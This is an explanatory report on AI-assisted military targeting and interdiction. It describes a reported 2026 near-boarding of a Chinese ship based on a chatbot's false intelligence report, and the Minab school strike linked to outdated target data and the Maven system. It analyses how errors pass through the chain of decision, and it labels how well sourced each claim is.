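# Reported near-misses in AI-assisted military targeting and interdiction, and how errors pass through the chain of decision

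## How military targets and ship boardings are decided, and where AI is used

In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN that US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East in spring 2026 because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. An analyst had produced the intelligence report with an AI chatbot. The story drew attention in September because a boarding could have led to fighting between the United States and China, and because the Pentagon was by then offering similar chatbots to its whole workforce.

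AI-assisted targeting is the use of software trained on data to find, describe or rank the things a military may attack. Similar software is now used in interdiction, which means stopping, boarding or seizing a vessel or cargo by military force or the threat of it. In both kinds of operation, a person gives the final order but relies on information that has passed through many earlier steps, most of which can introduce a false statement.

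### From raw information to a strike

The kill chain is the military's name for the steps from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. US doctrine summarizes these steps as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, which leaves out most of the staff work.

The work begins with collecting information. Satellites and drones take pictures, listening stations record radio and telephone traffic, informants provide information, and staff gather public material such as shipping records. Analysts then interpret this material. For example, an analyst might infer that a naval unit uses a walled compound seen in a photograph, perhaps from the vehicles in the yard or from an intercepted call. The analyst puts that conclusion into an intelligence report, a standard-format document for commanders and other analysts. These readers usually get the conclusion, a short description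 of the sources and some statement of confidence, but they rarely see the photograph or hear the call.

The next step is target development, in which specialists known as targeteers build a file recording the site's coordinates, what it does for the enemy, what damaging it would achieve, which weapon would suit, and what stands nearby. In target vetting, analysts check whether the intelligence behind the proposed target is accurate. In US practice, they include analysts from other intelligence agencies. Doctrine treats validation as a separate step, in which staff ask whether the target serves the commander's aims and whether the rules allow an attack. A military lawyer advises on the rules. Because the lawyer works from the facts in the file, a strike on a wrongly described building can pass legal review without anyone making a legal mistake.

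A commander then approves the target, refuses it or sends it back. If it is approved, an aircrew, ship or missile unit carries out the attack. A pilot who sees something that does not match the file can still call off the attack, but a crew that launches a cruise missile from hundreds of miles away usually cannot see the target. The whole sequence may take months for a fixed site, while staff may have only minutes to go through the same questions by phone and chat for a moving missile launcher.

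### From a suspicion to a boarding

An interdiction passes through many of the same offices but depends on different facts. Analysts first have to identify the ship, including its name, owner and flag (the country that registered it). They track it using its radio transponder, port calls and satellite pictures. The cargo is harder to identify because satellite pictures don't show what is inside a sealed container. The case for a boarding therefore tends to rely on documents and communications, such as the manifest (the ship's list of what it carries), customs filings, or intercepted messages between a shipper and a buyer.

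The resulting intelligence report goes to the command that covers those waters. Planners choose a boarding team, helicopters or small boats to carry it, and aircraft to watch over it. Lawyers look for a legal ground to stop the ship, such as the consent of the flag state or a wartime right to search neutral vessels for contraband. If the ship flies the flag of a major power, the commander's decision is also a diplomatic one. The team then hails the ship's master, goes aboard and opens the containers.

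A strike requires evidence of what a place is and does at the moment of attack, strong enough to justify destroying it, and an estimate of which civilians are nearby. A boarding can begin with less, roughly reasonable grounds to suspect that a particular ship is carrying a particular cargo, and the search then supplies the proof. The lower standard makes sense because a boarding party that finds tractor parts can apologize and leave, whereas a strike can't be undone. But it also lets an operation begin on an untested paper case, and the party can leave peacefully only if the ship's crew doesn't resist and the flag state's navy keeps its distance.

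### Language models, image classifiers and Maven

A language model is an AI system that produces text by predicting what follows from its input. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it computes a probability for every token it knows, given everything that came before. For an input c, the probability of a whole answer x₁…xₙ is the product of these single steps:

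P(x₁…xₙ | c) = p(x₁ | c) · p(x₂ | c, x₁) · … · p(xₙ | c, x₁…xₙ₋₁)

The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. A chatbot is such a model in conversation form.

A language model generates likely text without checking it against the world. Training makes true sentences likelier on subjects where the training text was plentiful and reliable, and further training on graded answers helps. But a false sentence can still be likelier than an admission of ignorance. A false statement that the model presents as fact is called a hallucination. Suppose a ship's manifest lists vacuum pumps, which are used in both food packing and uranium enrichment. If an analyst asks whether the cargo could belong to a weapons program, the phrase "weapons program" makes related words likelier in the answer. The answer may have the same even tone whether or not there is evidence for it, such as a purchase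 contract.

Many chatbots can also search databases. In retrieval-augmented generation, software finds passages that match the user's question and adds them to the model's input, and the model uses them to write its answer. The Department of War's announcement of its own chatbot site, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), says that this method and a link to Google Search "dramatically" reduce the risk of hallucinations, but it gives no figures. Some reduction is plausible, because a model with a ship's manifest in its input is less likely to make up a line of it. But the model can still wrongly connect two true but unrelated passages, or state an inference that neither supports.

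An image classifier is a much narrower tool than a chatbot. It assigns an image a label from a fixed list and a score, such as "truck, 0.91". Developers train it on pictures that people have labeled, and they can count its mistakes on labeled pictures held back from training. It may mistake a truck for a missile launcher, but it does not write a paragraph on why the launcher matters. A chatbot will do that on request, with reasons that read like an analyst's.

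The Maven Smart System contains tools of both kinds. The US government owns it and the data company Palantir develops it (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). US commands use it to combine intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps, and to propose targets and plan strikes. Officials told Terrill's outlet, Military Times, that it processes about 6 million pages of text a day. It began in 2017 as an effort to run machine learning on drone footage. Google, the first partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir then built the wider system. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, users see yellow boxes around possible targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones, and a recommender proposes a weapon for each target.

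Language models were added to Maven later. The Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, whose account GZERO Media (2026) carried, put the system's capacity at around 1,000 targets a day without them and 5,000 a day with models that include Anthropic's Claude. Other figures for Maven's speed are hard to reconcile with hers. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the agency that then oversaw the program, spoke in March 2026 of 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven in September with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the Iran war, or about 340 a day. Whitworth was probably counting the targets the software can list, and Stanley the targets that aircraft and missiles hit. None of these figures measures how many targets were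 correctly identified.

Officials told the Los Angeles Times, for *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, that Maven is in the middle of the kill chain, after the first intelligence inputs and before the later reviews. They said that before the attack on Iran, it cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. Chatbots are used earlier in the chain. In the ship episode, the analyst used one to assess the intelligence and write it up, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, which retold CNN's account.

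| Step | AI in reported use | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Image classifiers mark objects in drone and satellite pictures | Tom's Hardware |
| Analysis | A chatbot answers an analyst's questions about intelligence | Israel National News |
| Intelligence report | A chatbot turns findings into the standard format | Israel National News |
| Target development | Maven combines data, proposes targets and suggests weapons | Tom's Hardware |
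| Vetting | A Maven function, added after the strike on a school in Minab, flags inconsistent intelligence | Los Angeles Times |
| Legal review, command decision, execution | Lawyers, commanders and crews act on what the earlier steps supply | Los Angeles Times |

### The January 2026 strategy and GenAI.mil

These tools spread quickly in 2026, under orders from the Department of Defense. A January 9 memorandum from Secretary Pete Hegseth set out the AI Acceleration Strategy of the Department of War (2026), a name the department has also used since September 2025. Hegseth told the department to become an "AI-first" force and named seven projects to set the pace. One of them, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another, GenAI.mil, is to give "our three million civilian and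 military personnel, at all classification levels" access to leading AI models.

Much of the rest of the memo concerns speed. Hegseth wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release and made this a primary criterion for buying them. He set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute, and he listed test and evaluation, contracting and hiring among the areas where policies might be causing delays. He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what an AI system does and what people want from it. The strategy's public text has no instruction on how an analyst should check a model's answer before passing it on, though the strategy also has classified annexes. Analysts and officials told CNN that no single set of guidelines governs the use of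 these tools, according to *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* in The Indian Express.

GenAI.mil was already running when Hegseth issued the memo. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and the department added ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026. The department has taken longer to deliver the promised "all classification levels". The site is accredited for Impact Level 5, which covers controlled unclassified information, meaning material that is sensitive but not secret. Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026) distinguishes the site from the classified AI that the department is developing for combat, and lists the site's ordinary uses as planning, policy, logistics and administration.

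For classified work, the department took a different approach, announcing agreements in May 2026 with eight companies to supply AI for networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7 (Department of War, *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*). Level 6 covers secret data, and Level 7 is a semi-official term that people in the field generally use for top secret (Breaking Defense, 2026). The expansion to classified networks was still partly a plan in September, when James Mazol, the deputy undersecretary for research and engineering, said the department was "going to proliferate" frontier models to its secret, top secret and special access networks (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*).

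Mazol said GenAI.mil had 1.7 million users, about half a million of whom seemed to use generative AI nearly every day. He said roughly 80,000 people in the department used generative AI of any kind at the start of President Trump's second term. Within two days of his remarks, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a higher figure from the Pentagon's top AI officer. The figures probably differ because Mazol's was old, since the department had already given it in August. By either count, more than half of the three million had tried the site in under ten months.

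### What counts as a near-miss, and how well each case is known

A near-miss is an error that would have led to a wrongful or dangerous operation if someone had not caught it beforehand. Aviation uses the term more loosely, to include two aircraft passing too close and landing safely. Here, boarding and searching the wrong ship does not count, even if no shots were fired, because nobody caught the error before the boarding. A strike based on bad information that killed people, as in Minab, does not count either, although investigations of such strikes can reveal parts of the chain of decision that stay hidden when an operation never takes place.

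System faults with no operational effect are not near-misses either. For example, a chatbot might misread a manifest and the analyst notices, or a classifier might draw a box around a school bus that nobody proposes as a target. Such faults are presumably common, but outsiders rarely learn of them. Distinguishing a fault from a near-miss takes some judgment, since it depends on what would have happened next. An error found when aircraft are already in the air is closer to a near-miss than one found in a first draft, because far fewer people were left who might have stopped it.

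The cases also differ in how they became public, which this report marks with three labels. A claim is "reported by unnamed sources" when it comes from people whom journalists do not identify, even if they are officials. It is "acknowledged by officials" when a named official or an institution makes it on the record, and "documented in a published inquiry" when investigators state it in a public report.

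Each label applies to a single claim, because one event can carry several labels. The account of the Chinese ship rests entirely on unnamed sources, and the newspapers that retold CNN's story added no witnesses. On Minab, United Nations investigators have published a finding that the United States failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, but the account of how staff relied on Maven comes from officials who would not give their names. The labels also don't show whether a claim is true. For example, Stanley's figure of 13,000 targets is on the record, but nobody outside the government can count them.

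## The Chinese ship: a chatbot's answer that led to a planned boarding

The United States was at war with Iran when the false intelligence report circulated in spring 2026, and by early May the US Navy was blockading the country. *Leaked CIA analysis undermines Trump administration's claims of Iranian collapse* (NationofChange, 2026) describes a CIA analysis that estimated Iran could survive the blockade for at least three to four months before facing more severe hardship. A navy enforcing a blockade may stop ships of any flag that try to enter or leave the enemy's ports, so a plan to board a foreign merchant ship was not unusual in itself. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025, before the war, that a US special operations team had boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean the previous month and seized military-related goods on their way from China to Iran.

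It is unclear whether the ship in CNN's account came under the blockade. NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China* noted that CNN did not specify the ship's destination. The Times of Israel's *US nearly raided Chinese ship after AI falsely flagged ‘nuclear’ cargo* said the supposed components were going to Iran, which is a natural guess but unconfirmed.

### From the manifest to an intelligence report

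The analyst started with intelligence about the ship's manifest. It came from US Special Operations Command Pacific, the Hawaii headquarters for American special operations in that region, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. CNN did not report whether the intelligence was a full copy of the manifest, a partial translation or somebody's description of a few lines. Even a complete manifest describes goods briefly, often in a few words per container. At this point the analyst could have asked the command for the original document and compared it with customs filings, which normally give a standard code number for each type of goods.

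The analyst put a question to a chatbot instead, or as well. Nobody has published the question, although its wording could explain much of the answer. As in the earlier example of the vacuum pumps, a question that mentions a weapons program can steer the answer toward one. An analyst can test for this by asking again in neutral words, or by showing the list to an engineer who knows the equipment.

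The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) from government holdings, then wrongly identified the cargo as components of a nuclear weapons program. Combining sources this way can make a conclusion look better supported than it is. Suppose a company's website offers industrial pumps, and an intercepted call mentions a delivery to a weapons laboratory. Both may be accurate, but neither supports the conclusion that the pumps are the delivery in the call. A reader who sees both cited may think that each one does. The analyst could have opened both documents and looked for a link between them, such as a container number.

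Accounts of CNN's story differ on who combined the material. In most of them the chatbot did, but The Indian Express wrote that the analyst fed it both kinds. CNN could not establish which tool the analyst used, and the possibilities depend on which account is right. A chatbot that searched secret holdings itself would have needed access to a classified network, which rules out an ordinary public website but not a commercial model running on government servers. If the analyst pasted the material in, almost any chatbot is possible, but using an unclassified one would have been a security breach. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* raised GenAI.mil as a candidate but said its role was unclear. The site is a poor fit because it is accredited only for information up to the controlled unclassified level. Identifying the tool might not help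 much in judging its reliability anyway, since a former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones.

The analyst used AI again to put the conclusion into the usual format for intelligence reports, then distributed the result. A supervisor or a second analyst could have stopped the report at this point by asking for the underlying documents. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* pointed out that there is no information on which checks took place before the report reached the people preparing the operation. It is also unclear whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had introduced an error.

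### The preparations and the late check

Commanders treated the intelligence report as accurate, and preparations for an interdiction began, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. By the time preparations stopped, an armed team was getting ready to board and military planes were in the air. The planes may have been patrol aircraft, which often watch over a boarding, rather than "warplanes", as The Times of Israel called them. Staff could not check the claim by looking at the ship, but they could have asked the analyst what it was based on, or asked the people who handled the intercepts to reread them.

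Just before the operation, officials looked more closely and found that the analyst had used AI to help produce the intelligence report and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The military called off the boarding. Knowing that AI had helped write the report would not have shown that it was wrong, so the officials must have checked the cargo against another source, most likely the original intelligence on the manifest. If so, the evidence that exposed the error had been available from the start.

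CNN did not report what prompted the closer look. The boarding party and the ship's crew may have been lucky that one officer found the claim odd, or staff may be required to recheck the evidence before every boarding, in which case the procedure worked, though uncomfortably late.

The sourcing also varies by claim. The counts below come from the CNN passage quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), except the last, which comes from Israel National News.

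| Claim | Sources CNN gives |
|---|---|
| US forces made plans to intercept the ship | Four |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two of the four |
| Military planes were in the air | Two, one of whom also described the boarding party |
| The intelligence report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One, for both statements |
| A chatbot combined the material and misidentified the cargo | No number |
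| The analyst used AI again to write the intelligence report | No number |
| Officials found the error just before the operation | No number |
| Such hallucinations were not isolated | One |

The plan to intercept the ship is therefore the best-supported part of the story. The versions that follow CNN's wording most closely, such as those of the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026) and of a Romanian broadcaster, Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, don't give the number of sources for the steps that involved AI. Reporters often leave out the number when their sources agree, so this doesn't make the claim doubtful, but a reader cannot tell whether one person or four described the chatbot's part. The four sources also may not have witnessed the events themselves, since all of them could have heard the story at the same briefing. Some outlets attributed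 details to more sources when they retold the story. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, for example, credited all four with the details about the boarding party and the aircraft.

The remark that the intelligence report "almost started a war" is one person's judgment of what might have happened. Boarding the ship would have been a serious incident, but China could have responded with only a protest. The danger depended on facts that are not public. One is whether the ship was "Chinese" by its flag, its owner or its crew, since the flag matters most in law. Others are whether the crew would have resisted and whether a Chinese warship was close enough to intervene.

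The ship's name and the date are not public, and CNN tried but failed to learn what the cargo really was. Nobody has identified the officials who looked again. It is also unclear whether the analyst faced any consequences, whether the military withdrew the false intelligence report from the systems that had distributed it, and whether any rule changed. The Maritime Executive wrote that the ship continued on its commercial voyage, but the other accounts lack that detail, and the writer may have inferred it from the canceled boarding. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* reports that a Pentagon official said the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports.

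### Possible causes of the wrong answer

One of CNN's sources called the error a hallucination, a word that describes the result but not the cause. The model may have invented the link to a weapons program, but the public details also fit several other causes.

The chatbot may have misread the description of the goods. Many industrial products are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. Frequency converters, for example, control the speed of motors in paper mills and of the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Chinese companies send Iran a lot of dual-use equipment. Iranian customs logged roughly 1,300 shipments of it, according to reporting cited in The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Defense of Xi Hit by Embarrassing New Bombshell*. A model that treats a possible military use as the actual use would raise many false alarms about such cargo.

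A calculation with made-up numbers shows how badly this can go even with a fairly accurate tool. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 dual-use shipments is meant for a nuclear weapons program. The tool flags 95% of those, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 100,000 shipments, 100 are for the program, and the tool flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the other 99,900. The chance that a flagged shipment is really for the program is then

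95 / (95 + 4,995) ≈ 0.019

or about 2%. The exact figure depends on the assumptions, but most flags will be wrong whenever real cases are much rarer than the tool's false alarms. A flag is then a reason to look at the cargo documents, and a poor reason to send a boarding party.

A wrong match between names could have led to the same answer. Many Chinese characters share a spelling in Latin letters, so two unrelated companies can look identical in English-language records. If a pump maker and a military supplier share a spelling, a search for the first may return intercepts about the second, and the model may connect those intercepts to the ship.

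The chatbot may also have accurately summarized intelligence that was already wrong. The intelligence from Hawaii may have contained a bad translation, or a person on an intercepted call may have been guessing or lying. CNN reported that the chatbot misidentified the cargo, which counts against this explanation. But officials who learn that a chatbot helped write a false intelligence report may assume that the chatbot caused the error, and the public account doesn't show how they ruled out the alternatives.

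Or the chatbot's answer may have been more cautious than the intelligence report. It might have described the goods as "consistent with" nuclear use, and the analyst or the AI that wrote the final text might have dropped the qualification.

The saved conversation, if it exists, would settle much of this. It should contain the analyst's question, the answer and perhaps the passages the chatbot retrieved. If none of the material mentions nuclear work, the model probably invented the link. If a passage mentions nuclear work but concerns another company, the likely cause is a wrong match. If the passage concerns the right ship but is false, the error began with whoever wrote or said it. Comparing the chatbot's answer with the distributed text would show whether a qualification was lost in the rewriting. Knowing the real cargo would help less, because harmless industrial equipment would fit nearly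 all of these explanations.

The remedy depends on the cause of the error. A better model might not have invented a link or misread a product description, but it could still have repeated a false statement from Hawaii.

### How the standard format hid the weakness of the claim

Someone reading an answer in a chat window knows that a chatbot wrote it, can see the question that prompted it, and may notice a hedge or a strange phrase. The analyst's second use of AI removed these warning signs by turning the answer into a standard intelligence report, "the kind that is trusted by military officials", in the wording that Report carried. Officials then treated it as regular intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*.

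There are good reasons for that trust. Intelligence Community Directive 203, the common standard for analytic writing in US intelligence agencies, requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain how uncertain they are, and separate what the sources reported from their own inferences. When a person writes the document, the finished format is some evidence of this work. An officer who reads dozens of these documents a day can't repeat the analysis behind each one, so he or she relies on the format as a sign that somebody did it.

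A language model can write a claim up as an intelligence report without doing the analysis that such a report implies. In an invented example, a chatbot first answers that the frequency converters on a manifest "could be consistent with centrifuge use, though they are also common in industry". The analyst asks for this in report format and gets: "Vessel is carrying frequency converters for a uranium enrichment program. Sources: signals intelligence, open sources. Confidence: moderate." The second version uses no new evidence, but it states a possible use as fact and leaves out the innocent explanation. It includes a confidence level only because the template has a space for one. The real documents may have differed from each other less than these do, or more.

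The format also hid the claim's provenance, the record of where it came from and which people or tools changed it. A commander who reads "signals intelligence" learns that an intercept exists, but not that a chatbot picked it out and connected it to this ship. A commander who knew that would probably have asked to see the connection. Officials discovered the use of AI only when they examined the intelligence report closely, so they evidently hadn't noticed any label disclosing it.

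An analyst who writes the document by hand has to go through the claim again, including the line on sources, and may notice that the sources don't support it. By handing this task to AI, the analyst in this case gave up one of the last easy chances to catch the error. Analysts could write up weak claims in confident prose long before chatbots, and a tired one using a template could have done the same damage here.

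### Similar errors elsewhere

One of CNN's sources said this type of hallucination had not been an isolated occurrence in the intelligence community since AI tools began spreading through the government, but the remark included no number or example. The Maritime Executive reported that CNN's "sources" said comparable errors had happened before, which might suggest other canceled operations. The original remark is weaker, because it would also be true if analysts had caught all the other errors in a first draft.

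This weaker claim is easy to believe. Personnel entered tens of millions of prompts into GenAI.mil within five months, according to TechRadar. If 1 answer in 1,000 contained a false statement, 10 million prompts would produce 10,000 such answers. Most would concern staff emails, budgets and travel forms, and would have no bearing on an operation. A commander would need to know how many do, but nobody has published that number.

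### The Yinhe affair of 1993

US intelligence had made a very similar mistake 33 years earlier, without AI. In July 1993 the United States told China that the Yinhe, a Chinese container ship bound for the Gulf, was carrying thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride to Iran. Both can be used to make chemical weapons such as mustard gas, but they also have ordinary industrial uses. China investigated and denied that the chemicals were on board.

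In a statement of September 4, 1993, the Chinese Foreign Ministry said US warships and aircraft had followed the Yinhe, which then waited at sea for weeks because it could not enter port as planned. The governments eventually agreed to a search in the Saudi port of Dammam. Chinese and Saudi representatives examined the cargo with the help of American experts and found neither chemical. The United States accepted the result but refused to apologize. US officials said they had acted in good faith on intelligence from several sources, all of which had proved wrong.

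The Yinhe affair of 1993 shows that this kind of error can happen without AI. The older process did worse in one respect, because the Yinhe lost weeks and was fully searched, whereas in 2026 officials stopped before anyone boarded. The analysts in 1993 were also wrong despite having several sources. Agreement between sources is reassuring only if each learned the fact independently, and outsiders cannot tell whether they did in either case.

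In 1993 the claim went to Beijing through diplomatic channels, and China had time to deny it before the search. In 2026 a single analyst used AI twice, and planes took off without any reported approach to China. AI may have contributed to this difference by reducing the work between a first suspicion and a military plan, but the war with Iran is at least as good an explanation. The United States was not at war with Iran in 1993. Commanders at war tend to act on weaker evidence, and they have less reason to warn a ship they mean to surprise.

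Two cases are not enough to separate the effect of AI from the effect of the war. That would require comparing how often analysts issue false intelligence reports about cargo with and without a chatbot's help, under similar time pressure. The military could test this by having analysts with a chatbot and analysts without one assess the same old manifests, for shipments whose actual cargo is known.

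## The Minab school: old data in an AI-assisted targeting system

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, a US missile strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, killed more than 150 people, most of them children. This report includes the strike, although it was not a near-miss, because reporters have described its chain of errors in far more detail than that of any near-miss, partly by talking to officials who worked on the Pentagon's internal inquiry. The false claim about the school was years old before any software recommended the site for attack, whereas a chatbot apparently introduced the false claim in the case of the Chinese ship. People who know about the Minab strike disagree over how much the software mattered.

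The most careful count of the dead comes from Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian deaths in war. It identified at least 157 people by name, including 123 children, none older than 13. In April, the Minab prosecutor announced a total of 156, down from 168. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers had died, and Straight Arrow News and many other outlets repeated this. That figure may come from a misunderstanding, since the prosecutor described 168 as the earlier total for everyone killed. Early counts were bound to be uncertain because about 40% of the bodies could not at first be identified, according to an Iranian parliamentary spokesman.

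### A school with a military label

The school building once stood inside a naval compound of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. Satellite pictures from 2013 show a single compound, but by 2016 a fence separated the building from the base. The New York Times (2026) also found that the watchtowers nearby had disappeared and that the site had gained three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. According to a Bloomberg account carried by the Los Angeles Times, the separating walls and entrances were completed in about 2017. It is unclear exactly when the school opened.

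Reuters found that the school had a website and had been visible online for years, as reported in The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. A satellite image from December 2025, less than three months before the strike, shows dozens of children playing in the yard.

The US military's own data was far out of date. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of potential targets and supplies information from it to the regional commands. People briefed on the inquiry's early findings told The New York Times that the agency's data on Minab still labeled the school building as a military target when it reached Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters running the war. Centcom officers then used the data to create the coordinates for the strike.

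The building's exact label on the target list remains uncertain. In a Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), one person familiar with the strike said the building was listed as a factory. A second person said the list included an arms depot in the same area, but did not know whether the missiles had missed the depot or officials had mistaken the school for it. Airwars relays an Iranian news agency's description of the site, which mentions a car repair shop and a place that made furniture and household appliances. That might explain a factory label, though no official has made that connection.

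Whether the building had its own entry affects how someone could have caught the error. If it did, a review of that entry would have required someone to look at the building. If only an entry for the whole compound covered it, an analyst could have correctly confirmed that the Guard still used the compound without ever considering the corner with the playground. The Times account supports the first possibility, because its sources said the coding labeled the school building itself.

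At least one analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a digital tool that had no connection to the main target database, so the note never reached the commanders who later approved the strike. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. In a letter to the defense secretary, the Office of Senator Tim Kaine wrote that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a military target after the analyst raised the concern. Nobody has explained publicly what those reviews involved. If reviewers checked only that the entry was complete and its coordinates were right, they could have approved it repeatedly without learning what the building was used for.

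### MIDB and MARS

The main target database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s, and staff still enter much of its data by hand. A newer system with AI features, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), will eventually replace it, but the change is years behind schedule. The Decoder reports that at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. An analyst may therefore correctly identify a school in satellite pictures without the target list changing, unless someone also copies the finding into MIDB.

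The military had reason to expect trouble. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported long-standing deficiencies in the system. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was already 10 or 20 years old. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the early Maven project, said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. The Iranian navy was a low priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which paid more attention to Iran's missiles and to China and North Korea.

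A former senior defense official said in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* that designating a building takes specialists and several layers of oversight, but afterward its entry may go without review until someone considers a strike. Postponing review is a sensible way to save labor if the review before a strike is thorough, but it fails badly if a war begins with hundreds of strikes at once, because all the postponed reviews then have to be done in the same few weeks.

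The age of the Minab information is also uncertain. CNN's sources said the data on the Guard facility beside the school was more than ten years old. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then the walls were up and the play areas were visible from above. If both figures are right, the pictures were newer than the written entry, and an attentive person could have found the school in material the military was already using. In that case, newer pictures alone would not have prevented the strike, because someone would also have had to use them to check whether the building was still military.

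### Warnings before the strike

In the weeks before the war, analysts had thousands of target records to update and could not finish. They started with mobile targets and sites that threatened US forces, according to Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), which summarized a CNN report from July. Fixed sites came later, and the facility next to the school was among those they did not reach. The order made some sense, since a missile launcher can move within an hour and a naval base can't. But a building's use can change, which can remove the reason for attacking it even though its recorded coordinates are still correct.

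Both MIDB and MARS marked old records as needing a fresh review. Three people familiar with the decisions told CNN that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency", in the rush to supply targets, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. According to Harici, only a senior officer could approve adding a target to a strike list, so the decision was probably not a clerk's oversight. A White House official told CNN that the investigation was continuing, and the US government neither confirmed nor denied the account.

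CNN's account is damaging, but it leaves out how many records carried a warning. If nearly every fixed site had one, the warnings could not have helped commanders tell the school from a barracks where nothing had changed, and obeying all of them would have delayed much of the attack. If only a few dozen sites had one, analysts could have checked them in a day or two, and the decision to go ahead is much harder to defend. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) cites CNN's report that much of the intelligence for the opening strikes was more than ten years old, which suggests the warnings were common. That would explain why commanders got used to approving records that carried them, but it would also mean the commanders knew how weak the data was as a whole.

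Ordinary checks should have caught the problem even without a warning. Centcom's officers are responsible for checking what the DIA sends them. When the agency's data is old, intelligence officers are also expected to compare it with material from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies satellite imagery. Target vetting is optional under US doctrine, but a former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it before the first day of a campaign, according to The Decoder. Centcom did review its targets in some form before the war, but it remains unclear whether it asked for vetting.

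### The missing civilian-harm review

Another group of staff might have found the school without relying on the DIA's entry. In a 2019 law, Congress ordered the Pentagon to reduce civilian casualties, and the Biden administration built up teams for this purpose after a drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians in 2021. According to Michigan Public (2026), these teams helped commanders plan targets and check that they were really military sites. The teams also mapped the civilians near a target and looked for safer ways to attack it.

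About 200 people once worked on this mission. Hegseth cut the staff by roughly 90%, and Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one. Straight Arrow News, citing ProPublica, reports that officials later refilled a few of Centcom's positions to help with the Iran campaign.

No one on the civilian-harm staff reviewed the Minab site. Officials on the inquiry blamed the cuts and a decision to leave the group out of planning and operations. Because of that decision, even a full team of ten might not have seen the site. The review was never mandatory, although it had become routine in recent years. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that US forces had made improvements that included advice on the civilian environment, the use of several intelligence sources, and confirmation before approval that the target was lawful.

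The officials could not say whether a civilian-harm review would have raised doubts about Minab. There are good reasons to think it would have, because people who map civilian life around a naval base look for schools and clinics, and this school appeared in public satellite images and had a website. But the old team may have been too small to review so many targets. US forces hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours, or over 100 for each of the team's ten members. The team could have searched a map around each site if it had started weeks earlier, but it could not have studied every site closely.

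### The strike and the assessment afterward

February 28 was a Saturday, the start of the Iranian working week, and children were in class. Iranian authorities reported the first strikes in the area at about 10:45 a.m., according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. The school announced it was closing, and teachers called parents to collect their children. Many parents had half an hour or less to get there. A teacher who survived told reporters that the first missile hit at around 11:16 and the second less than a minute later. A Red Crescent doctor said the principal had moved some students to the prayer room for safety, and that the second missile hit that room.

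The weapons were ship-launched Tomahawk cruise missiles. The Los Angeles Times reports two missiles, while the legal and security journal Just Security describes three strikes. The launch crew could not see the yard, so the last person with a realistic chance of noticing the error was someone working on the target before the launch.

The assessment after the strike was also incomplete. Its first two stages were finished within a week and indicated that the United States had hit the school. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*, reported for CNN that by early July the military had not ordered the third stage, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. A US official replied that the internal inquiry was meant to replace the third stage and that both could not happen at once, but one of Cohen's sources disagreed.

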